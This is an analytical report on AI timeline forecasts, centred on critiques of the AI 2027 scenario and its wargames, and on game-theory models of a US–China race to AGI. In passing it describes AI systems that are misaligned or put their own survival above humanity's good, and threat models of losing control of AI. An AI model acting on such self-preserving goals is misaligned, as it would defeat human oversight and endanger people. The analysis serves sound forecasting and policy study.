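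That had not happened by November 2026, at least in public models. In 2025, the tasks that models completed half the time were roughly four times as long as those they completed 80% of the time. If that ratio still holds, 27 hours at 50% reliability corresponds to about seven hours at 80%. Reaching two work-years would then take about nine more doublings, or until the second half of 2029 at 3.6 months per doubling. OpenBrain's model is internal, and companies may have better systems than they release, but a modest lead would not close this gap. A superhuman coder might also need to handle only tasks shorter than two work-years, so the forecasters' choice of threshold matters a great deal.

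### From a faster coder to superintelligence

The scenario measures AI's effect on research with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI does not speed up at first, so the authors' model averages the two:

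overall speed = (multiplier + 1) ÷ 2

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier for algorithms | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | 5.5 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 25.5 |

AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but research on algorithms goes only four times faster because experiments still take time and computing power. The fourfold figure is a judgement, since there is no record of what such a workforce would achieve.

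AI 2027 dates each later milestone by estimating how long people alone would need to reach it, then dividing that time by the expected speed-up from AI. If people would need ten years, the step takes six months when AI makes the work 20 times faster on average, and two years when AI makes it five times faster. In the scenario, getting from a superhuman coder to an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task takes nine months. That leaves governments very little time for diplomacy, and a smaller speed-up would give them more.

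### The argument over the timelines model

The most detailed criticism of the forecast is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal (2025). The physicist examined the code that produced the dates for a superhuman coder and concluded that its basic structure had little justification.

The main target is a curve to which the forecasters gave about a 40% probability. It starts with a task length of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling then takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is

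4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

However many doublings there are, the total never reaches 45 months. The curve therefore rises to an infinite task length in under four years, whatever length it starts from. It also makes the forecasters' large disagreement about the threshold almost irrelevant:

| Threshold for a superhuman coder | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time with steady doubling | Time on the accelerating curve |
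|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten work-years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The second threshold is 80 times as long as the first, but the accelerating curve reaches it only about eight months later. These figures leave out any speed-up from AI research, which the model adds separately. titotal reports that when a Reddit user replaced the starting length of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

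The forecasters offered several reasons to expect acceleration. One was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks requires few new skills and is easier than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for AI, because there are far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from. The forecasters withdrew another argument, about the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it, which counted against acceleration if it was valid at all.

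titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, though one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made research on algorithms only 3% to 30% faster. This is an informal kind of validation, and the model failed it. In a second version of the model, which the forecasters preferred, they fitted a curve to scores on a set of research-engineering tests, but the code used dates that they had chosen themselves. They had also publicised a graph of AI progress that did not come from the model.

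None of this gives a better date. titotal drew six curves, each with some support in the past data, and endorsed none of them. Their forecasts ranged from less than a year to never. METR's later figures come closest to the curve that continues the fast doubling of 2024 and 2025. That curve reaches the shorter threshold in mid-2027 and the longer one in mid-2029.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments on the critique. They accepted several errors, apologised for the graph and paid titotal $500 under a scheme that rewards finding mistakes, but maintained that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility. They argued that forecasters have to include important factors even without data on them, and that an imperfect public model is better than a private hunch because others can criticise it. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* also argues that titotal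 sometimes demanded too close a match with the past.

The reply is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, but it also changes what kind of evidence the model provides. Lifland wrote that he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs, but "probably implicitly did to some extent". He also agreed that readers could have mistaken the result for a simple extension of measured trends. The model is better understood as a way for experienced forecasters to work out what their beliefs imply. It did change those beliefs somewhat, since Kokotajlo moved his expected date to 2028 largely because of it.

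### Revised dates and a first grade

The title of the scenario suggests more confidence in 2027 than its authors had. In a later note, AI Futures Project says that when the scenario came out, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster puts 10% on the years before 2027, 20% on 2027 and 70% on the years after it, with less than 20% on any one of them. The most likely year is 2027, but a later date is far more probable. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

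The dates then moved later. By June 2025, Lifland's revised model had medians of 2029 and 2030, depending on the method, but still gave roughly a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model of when advanced AI would arrive and how fast progress would be afterwards. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had adapted the original model and expected slower progress, reports that three AI 2027 authors moved towards its view during 2025, but that Kokotajlo and Lifland returned to earlier dates in the first quarter of 2026.

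Such revisions are a good sign in a forecaster, but they cause problems for anyone who has built a policy or a game on the original dates. A government that planned around March 2027 would have had to change its plans several times in a year.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The estimate depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%, while treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they consider less informative. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected some further delay because growth in computing power and staff would slow.

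Few scenarios contain so many predictions precise enough to score, and fewer still are followed by a published self-assessment showing that they predicted faster progress than occurred. This assessment only partially validates AI 2027. It covers 2025, the part of the forecast that relied most on existing trends, and does not test the steep acceleration predicted for 2027 or any of the actions the scenario attributes to Washington and Beijing.

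Qualitative predictions are harder to grade because a general description can easily seem to have come true. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog asked why the project had marked descriptions of Agent-1 as mostly correct when, on its own graph, no existing model could handle tasks long enough to count as Agent-1.

Others have also graded the scenario's predictions. The *AI 2027 Tracker* gives each prediction its own page, with evidence for and against and one of six grades, from "confirmed" to "not yet testable". Its creator has no connection with the scenario's authors but uses their grading as one of several reference points, so agreement between the two is not entirely independent confirmation. FutureSearch, which had found the scenario far-fetched, wrote a year later that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked close to reality.

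### Playing the scenario

In the exercise, players keep the scenario's pace of AI progress but make the human decisions. Steven Adler describes a run with about a dozen people. One played the American president, another the chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI. Every character had some influence over AI development, and the players drew on their own experience in fields such as AI and national security. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which the AI grew more capable.

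A dice roll at the start of the exercise decides the AI's values. In Adler's run, it produced an AI that was not malicious but would put its own survival above the good of humanity. Using dice is sensible because researchers do not know how to give an AI the goals they want. It also lets different runs explore different possibilities, whereas Agent-4 is always misaligned in the written scenario. But the designer has to decide how many results stand for a dangerous AI. If four sides out of six do, about two-thirds of runs will begin with one, so finding that most runs had a dangerous AI would only reflect the odds the designer chose.

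A facilitator from the AI 2027 team guides the game and has to decide quickly whether an inventive plan works, which is hard when the plan belongs to a superhuman AI. Adler points out that the plans he made for the AI were probably worse than a real superintelligence's. A facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed more easily, but then the AI's power depends on the facilitator's beliefs about AI, a problem that Intelligence Rising shares.

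Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the exercise to focus on animals. Its *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a three-hour game in Warsaw in September 2025, in which 19 leaders of the animal movement played governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners and others. The organisers had first run the AI 2027 exercise unchanged, then tried an animal-welfare version at another event. The Warsaw game's scenario began in January 2029, and after the second of four rounds the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI.

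The American team tightened chip controls, China made more of its own chips, and a short agreement to pause AI development collapsed. By the last round, China was stockpiling food and a world war seemed close. Fear of war and food shortages crowded out concern for animals. One player said the game had made them sad, and another came away thinking that the movement was quickly running out of time to influence the future.

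Sentient Futures reports that all its runs ended with the United States and China heading for conflict. It warns that the game was not meant to predict the future, and that the results were only as good as the players' ability to imagine their characters' views. Animal advocates may have no special insight into how Chinese leaders would respond to chip controls. Next time, the organisers would change the rules so that more of the players' actions concerned animals and fewer concerned the AI race.

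### Why the game cannot confirm the scenario

These endings add little evidence for *AI 2027*, because the later exercises took their pace from the scenario. Around 25 exercises had informed the scenario, and the later ones also produced a dangerous race between the United States and China. If AI goes from useful to superhuman within a few rounds, players have little time to build trust, test an AI properly or inspect a rival's data centres. A frantic race is then likely whether or not real AI will develop that quickly.

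The exercise shares the scenario's pace, and the people who wrote the scenario also guide it, so their beliefs about AI affect what works in it. Many players are likely to have read the scenario beforehand. Sentient Futures wrote its own opening and changed the game's subject. But it started from the same game and had early advice from the AI Futures Project, so its runs are more like additional runs of that game than a separate study.

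The rules of probability show why this matters. For someone who wants to know whether the scenario is right about US–China rivalry,

odds after the exercise = odds before × P(similar result if it is right) ÷ P(similar result if it is wrong)

Suppose this person starts with a 20% belief that the scenario is right. An exercise that borrows its assumptions might give a similar result 90% of the time if the scenario is right and 85% of the time if it is wrong. Seeing a similar result would then raise the person's belief only to 21%. Now suppose designers with different assumptions built an exercise that would give a similar result 90% of the time if the scenario is right but only 30% of the time if it is wrong. The same result would then raise the belief from 20% to 43%. These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, a result is weak evidence for the scenario if it is almost as likely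 when the scenario is wrong as when it is right.

The original 25 exercises have a similar limit. They may have improved the scenario by showing its authors moves they had not thought of. But if an author uses a player's idea in a story, and players later act out that story, the idea still has only one source. It would help to know how many of the exercises included each major event, and whether it also occurred when the facilitator assumed slower progress.

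More informative runs would remove the exercise's connections to the forecast one at a time. Facilitators who disagree with the forecast could run the game, or players could face the same decisions with the 2027 changes spread over five years. Designers could also swap the characters of the two governments. In the scenario, Washington brushes off China's interest in a treaty in August 2027 and, in the race ending, rejects a much better offer in November. One group of players could be briefed that Washington is cautious and competent and Beijing is reckless, and another group the reverse. If the outcome also reversed, it would depend on how the briefing portrays the two governments, and neither version would be evidence of which portrayal is accurate.

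### Readers in government

The team behind AI 2027 says that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and that team members spoke at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026) says that Vice President JD Vance reportedly read the scenario, though this does not show that it changed an American decision. On its *About Us* page, AI Futures Project offers to run the exercise for others or help them run it themselves. An official who reads the forecast and then spends an afternoon playing the exercise may feel that the game has confirmed the forecast.

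Attention from governments can also affect whether a forecast comes true. American officials who believe the scenario might improve security at AI companies, which would make the model theft it describes less likely. In the scenario, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan because China is falling steadily behind for lack of chips and the island supplies more than 80% of America's AI chips. If real Chinese leaders accepted that reasoning, the forecast could help cause the crisis it describes, even if AI progressed much more slowly than it predicts.

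## Payoff models of a US–China race to AGI

A reader can change one assumption in a payoff model and work out the effect by hand, which is much harder with a four-hour role-play or a scenario like AI 2027. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a RAND model small enough for a reader to examine every part.

### A single choice of pace

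Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one will build AGI. It receives A, and the other receives B, the benefit of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the country that keeps the baseline pace comes first with probability x, which lies between 0 and 0.5. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

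The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country is cautious | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

Subtracting the top row from the bottom row gives the gain from accelerating:

against a cautious rival: (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

against an accelerating rival: (0.5 − x)(A − B)

In both cases, accelerating raises the country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. The cost c appears only in the first line because, in the second, the rival's acceleration has already triggered it.

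If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. Each then ends up with c less than under mutual caution, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, each country does best by matching its rival, which makes this a coordination game. It has two equilibria, mutual caution and mutual acceleration, in which neither country gains by changing its choice alone. Both countries prefer mutual caution.

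Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and c is 1.

| One country's payoff | x = 0.3 | x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, rival is cautious | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| It is cautious, rival accelerates | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 5 |

At x = 0.3, (0.5 − x)(A − B) is 1.6, so both countries accelerate. At x = 0.4 it is 0.8, and mutual caution becomes stable. The switch comes at x = 0.375. There are no data from which to estimate x, because no two countries have yet finished such a race. An analyst would need to know how much safety work slows a national programme and how often a slower programme reaches AGI first.

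Abraham and colleagues summarise their main result as a comparison between the first-mover advantage and the cost of accelerating. Under their equations, mutual caution is easier to sustain than this summary suggests, because the advantage is multiplied by the extra chance of winning it. In the example, where the advantage is 8 and x = 0.4, mutual caution is stable once c exceeds 0.8, a tenth of the advantage. Once c exceeds 4, it is stable at any value of x. An official who reads only the summary might conclude that mutual caution cannot last unless AGI's dangers outweigh the full first-mover advantage.

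### How sure must each country be?

A stable cautious outcome is no guarantee that the countries will reach it. At x = 0.4, accelerating gains a country 0.8 if its rival also accelerates, but loses it 0.2 if the rival is cautious. If t is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected gain from accelerating is 0.8 − t. A country should therefore hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. If c were 4 instead of 1, 20% would be enough. In general, the required confidence is

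t > (0.5 − x)(A − B) ÷ c

Inspections and other ways of verifying restraint are therefore clearly useful in a coordination game, since they can raise t without changing any payoff. Abraham and colleagues recommend ways for the two governments to share information and check each other's commitments. At x = 0.3, the required confidence would be 160%, so even certainty that the rival would hold back would not be enough, and an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections.

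### Who pays for haste

Abraham and colleagues report that in all the games they analyse, a country will want to accelerate if it believes that its rival will. This holds however large c is, because c cancels out when the country compares its options. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in the same way. In its model, the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's calculation, so each side acts on its fear of coming second.

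The cancellation depends on a rule about who triggers the cost. Abraham and colleagues describe two types of AGI, a lower-risk type produced at the baseline pace and a higher-risk type produced by acceleration. Only one country builds AGI. If the cautious country beats an accelerating rival, the AGI is the lower-risk type, but both countries still incur c.

Suppose instead that the countries pay c only if an accelerating country wins. This variant is not among the games in the RAND report. Keep A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.3, and raise c to 6. Against an accelerating rival, a cautious country now gets

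0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (2 − 6) = 0.2

If it accelerates too, an accelerating country is bound to win, so it gets

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 − 6 = 0

Caution is now the better reply even to a rival that is racing, because the cautious country has a 30% chance of reaching AGI first and preventing the disaster, and it would lose that chance by accelerating. Under RAND's rule, the same numbers give −1.6 for caution and 0 for acceleration.

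The new rule does not always favour caution, however. The next table shows what happens at x = 0.3 as the cost rises.

| Cost c | If any acceleration triggers it (RAND) | If only an accelerating winner triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both accelerate | Both accelerate |
| 1.6 to 2.3 | Two equilibria | Both accelerate |
| 2.3 to 5.3 | Two equilibria | Two equilibria |
| Above 5.3 | Two equilibria | Both are cautious |

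At moderate costs, the new rule makes racing more tempting, because a country that accelerates alone may lose, and then nobody bears the cost. At high costs, neither country needs to trust the other under the rule.

Which rule is better depends on the danger. If the main worry is that a hasty winner will lose control of its AGI, the second rule fits. RAND's rule fits a war during the race, or a losing country that finishes its own unsafe system a few months later. Abraham and colleagues put both kinds of danger into c, so a more realistic model would probably charge part of the cost under each rule. Their finding that a country always follows its rival into a race comes from how they assigned the cost and should not guide a government that mainly fears a loss of control.

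### A published model in which pausing can pay

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also makes the risk of catastrophe depend on the winner. It models a race to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that paused for safety has none. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe is a multiple of that.

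Each country's chance of winning depends on the gap in capability, on who is racing, and on a parameter called σ. When σ is low, a small lead almost guarantees victory. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these thresholds:

| | Mutual pause becomes stable | Pausing pays even against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | Catastrophe costs 1.6 times the value of a safe win | 8.9 times |
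| σ = 0.2 | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both countries pause, and in Preemption both race. Trust has two equilibria, like RAND's coordination game. In Subversion, which is possible only when one country is ahead, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both countries chose the same policy. With σ at 0.1, it would still win 81% of the time after pausing against a racing rival, which lets it be careful. The laggard keeps racing until the loss from a catastrophe reaches about 3.9 times the value of a safe win. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of risky technology races, the laggard is more cautious. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

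The case for a pause in Roussel and colleagues' model also depends partly on its rules. If both countries pause, one still wins safely later, and neither loses anything by waiting. A government that expects AGI to cure diseases or rescue its economy would count the delay as a loss. In the model's formula one country always wins, so σ measures how much the race depends on luck, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The 15% is their own estimate, based on surveys in which researchers gave widely different answers.

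They also argue that a stable pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly see AI as dangerous, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but we can't infer from them whether leaders in Washington or Beijing would consider catastrophe one, two or nine times as bad as victory is good.

Other models handle the cost differently again. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the danger is private: each unsafe choice adds to a company's own risk. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) leaves the cost out of the contest between states. Each state there maximises

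own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ is a positive number that measures rivalry. Safety work slows growth in capability and brings no benefit that this formula counts, so both states cut it to the minimum. No level of danger could change their minds, since danger does not appear in what they are trying to maximise.

### Two forerunners and the value of secrecy

The RAND model descends from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared as a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

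score = capability − safety

The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. A larger µ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners. Each team also has a level of enmity, e, which measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then vary what the teams know. With µ set at 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

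| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too, but more information makes it more dangerous. When every team knows everything, the leading team cuts safety just far enough that its closest rival gives up. At full enmity, its safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster and a lead of 1 or more means no chance. Teams that know nothing cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race, so they are less willing to take the risk.

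This seems to suggest that the United States and China would be safer if neither knew how far the other had got. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show that the advice depends on luck. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the weaker state win sometimes, according to

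P(first state wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of victory if m is 1, and more than 99% if m is 10.

When capabilities are public knowledge, states that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Unless a small lead is highly decisive, the first effect is stronger, so a race is safer when both states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. A government deciding whether to publish its progress would therefore want to know m, which is no easier to measure than x.

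Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner affects safety. The race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's influence on safety grows, because safety becomes a public good. Each state bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. Abraham and colleagues model the extreme case, in which one accelerating loser is enough to cause the full harm.

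### Playing more than once

Governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also analyse a game with many rounds. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries collect an interim return from the AI they already have and play another round. If AGI arrives, they receive the payoffs of the one-round game and the game ends. On average, p/(1 − p) rounds pass without AGI, which is one round if p is 0.5 and nine if p is 0.9.

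Suppose first that each country picks a pace and keeps it. Let g be the interim return from mutual caution minus the return from accelerating alone. Mutual caution is stable if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < g

With x at 0.3 and the other numbers as before, the expression in square brackets is 0.6. Caution then has to yield at least 0.6 more per round than accelerating alone if p is 0.5, but only about 0.07 more if p is 0.9, because the countries expect to receive interim returns for longer.

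But g could easily be negative, since a company that spends less on safety may have better products to sell next year. In that case, a long wait for AGI makes caution harder to sustain. At x = 0.4, mutual caution was stable in the one-round game, but at p = 0.9 it breaks down if accelerating alone earns just 0.03 more per round.

Countries can also respond to what the other has done. Under a "grim trigger" agreement, both are cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If interim returns are zero, the agreement holds when

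(1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

At x = 0.3, this is true for any p above 0.375, even though the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that cheats has better odds of winning for one round, but then faces a race that leaves both countries worse off.

The punishment works only if the other country notices the cheating. With the same numbers, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least ten rounds. If the chance is 50%, two rounds are enough, so inspectors have to detect cheating faster when AGI seems closer.

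Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI constant and suggest that future work let it change. If the chance rises over time, it could undo the agreement, because in the example the trigger stops working once AGI is more than 62.5% likely to arrive in each round. If both countries can see that point coming, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, since the race will start anyway. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they race from the beginning. In practice nobody could foresee the date so precisely, and that uncertainty may help the agreement hold.

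*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) replaces rounds with a continuous race between two firms, which can choose any speed from a complete pause to the maximum. Safety research advances at its own fixed rate. If the hazard is low enough, no equilibrium keeps two tied firms permanently at the pace of safety research. In the version where the hazard grows steadily, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. Funding more safety research would then not be enough to stop a race, although the firms would have better safety tools.

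### Sabotage as an equilibrium

Countries in the games described so far can only choose how they develop their own AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) lets the United States and China interfere with each other. The first game is a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other's programme. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root adds growing shared risks, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of AGI to others.

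In both RAND models, a large enough common danger could lead the rivals to cooperate. The models differ on whether continued dealings between Washington and Beijing would calm the race. Repeated interaction can sustain restraint in the model of Abraham and colleagues, but it adds to the instability in Root's.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) see sabotage as a possible source of stability. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If the threat works, no state makes the bid and little sabotage is needed. A one-round game with simultaneous moves cannot represent this threat, because neither country can see the other's move before deciding whether to attack. Mutual sabotage in such a game is therefore not evidence that deterrence would fail.

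### Is the model "mathematically neutral"?

Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral" and an objective way for policymakers to discuss the race. This is fair in one sense, because the algebra isn't biased towards any value of A, B, c or x. Someone who thinks AGI will bring lasting dominance can enter a large A − B, and someone who fears extinction can enter a large c, but both have to accept the result.

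The model's structure is less neutral. AGI always arrives, so the countries cannot choose to do without it. Both have the same payoffs and beliefs. Acceleration always improves a country's chances and adds to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list most of these assumptions as limitations. In an appendix, they work out which games result if x is above 0.5, so that caution improves a country's chances, or if c is negative. They leave unequal payoffs, differing beliefs and a race that never produces AGI to future work.

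The assumption about danger can be disputed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states may misjudge each other. A faster and more transparent race might therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself the danger, because rivals in a hurry neglect safety and security. If Kreps is right, acceleration reduces one of the dangers included in c. If that effect were large enough to make c negative, both countries would be better off racing. Abraham and colleagues dismiss a negative c as implausible. They may be right about AGI as a whole, but this is a judgement about the world that can't be derived from the model.

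The assumption of equal payoffs is also doubtful. Abraham and colleagues, like Chan, note evidence that China may be more interested in spreading AI widely than in developing the most advanced models. Suppose China would be almost as happy to come second, so that its B is 8 while America's remains 2. Let A be 10, c be 1 and x be 0.3. If America were cautious, accelerating would gain China only 0.4 from better odds of winning, which is less than the cost, so China would prefer to be cautious too. But America accelerates whatever China does, and China then gains 0.4 by accelerating too, so both countries race even though only America wanted to. An American analyst who saw the Chinese programme speed up might take it as proof that China had wanted a race all along.

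Analyses that use similar tools support very different policies. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until someone designs a way to coordinate. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the prisoner's dilemma and argue that racing is not in a country's own interest, partly because it makes the rival more likely to race. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. The reasoning could be correct in all three cases because each starts from different payoffs, none of which comes from observing a race.

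Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum advise readers to look only at how their table ranks the outcomes and to place little weight on the numbers. That is sensible for a table written by hand, and the ranking is enough to find which pairs of choices are stable. The advice is less useful for the RAND model, where the numbers determine the ranking. Raising x from 0.3 to 0.4 changes whether a country prefers racing alone to mutual caution, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

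The best defence of such simple models is that they help people find what they disagree about. Abraham and colleagues hope theirs will help policymakers separate the risks of the technology from those created by incentives, which international coordination might address. In RAND's own exercises, officials split over China policy according to their beliefs about the first-mover advantage, which the model expresses as a number, A − B. Two advisers arguing about whether China can be trusted may find that they agree about China but disagree about x, because one thinks safety work would delay the American programme by a month and the other by a year. They could then ask engineers about the delay. A model with 40 parameters might describe the race better, but the advisers would probably never find the parameter they disagreed about.

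This defence supports using the model to organise an argument, but not the forecast that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. That forecast requires either that (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c or that each government expects the other to race, and Abraham and colleagues measure neither.

Leaders' beliefs matter even more if they can attack. In the collection with Kreps and Brundage, Karl Mueller points out that fear of a rival's decisive AGI weapon could lead a state to strike first, even if such a weapon is technically impossible. RAND's two-player game Breakwater is also about preventive attack.

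## Scenario models for countries other than the United States and China

Most of the games and models described so far leave countries such as Canada, Germany and Brazil with little to decide. The payoff models of the AGI race have only two players, and Intelligence Rising's designers left out other countries partly because those countries had rarely changed the outcome. Their governments still have to choose an AI strategy. Many analysts call these countries middle powers, meaning that they have some influence but cannot match the United States or China in advanced AI.

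An adviser to a middle power can deduce what will happen from the single force that seems most important, or describe several futures and look for a strategy that does tolerably well in all of them. The two methods can produce different advice even if advisers agree about what each future would be like.

### From automated research to three outcomes

AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) reasons from a single driver, the automation of AI research. It is by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens. Amadori describes Alfour and Miotti as colleagues at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a global ban on superintelligence. Despite the title, their model is a chain of reasoning in words:

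1. No international agreement prevents dangerous AI development.
2. AI systems take over the main bottlenecks of AI research, so a country's progress depends on how good its best AI is at that research.
3. The country with the best AI therefore improves fastest, and its lead widens.
4. A wide enough lead brings overwhelming military power.
5. Each superpower sees this coming and races to get there first.

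The race can then end in three ways. One superpower wins and permanently dominates the rest of the world. A superpower loses control of its AI, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Or a superpower that is falling behind attacks while it still can, starting a major war. An attack becomes likely if AI progress is easy to predict or the leader fails to hide its programme, because the laggard can then tell that it is about to lose.

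Middle powers have poor prospects because they can neither keep up with the superpowers nor force them to stop. The authors consider two possible exceptions. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are critical to the AI supply chain and could delay a programme by refusing to sell to it, but the authors expect superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but they would struggle to define which research would trigger the threat, and a nuclear strike leaves no room for gradual escalation.

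The remaining option is "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes that it wins. For this to work, the superpower must be the first to develop overwhelmingly powerful AI, avoid a war and keep control of its AI. It must then respect its ally's sovereignty, although the ally could do nothing if it didn't.

This bleak position does not by itself count against an alliance, because a major war or a loss of control would also harm a neutral country. These risks count equally against every option unless the alliance changes their likelihood or makes the ally a target. If it does neither, the choice between alliance and neutrality depends on whether the patron wins and how much better it would treat an ally than an outsider.

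### Does a lead always widen?

The argument depends heavily on its third step. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one of them six months behind. If AI capability doubles every year, the follower always has 71% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the follower has less than 2%. Faster progress therefore makes the same delay matter far more, as the argument requires, but it doesn't lengthen the delay. The delay grows only if the leader gains something that the follower won't also gain six months later, and it shrinks if the follower can copy, steal or buy the leader's work.

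A leader could lengthen the delay by using its AI to interfere with its rivals' development, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. RAND has simulated competing blocs that differ in how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have. Depending on the conditions, the blocs converge or the gaps between them become irreversible. A runaway lead is therefore possible, but automated research does not guarantee one. Widespread deployment can also create a lasting gap if the profits pay for further investment.

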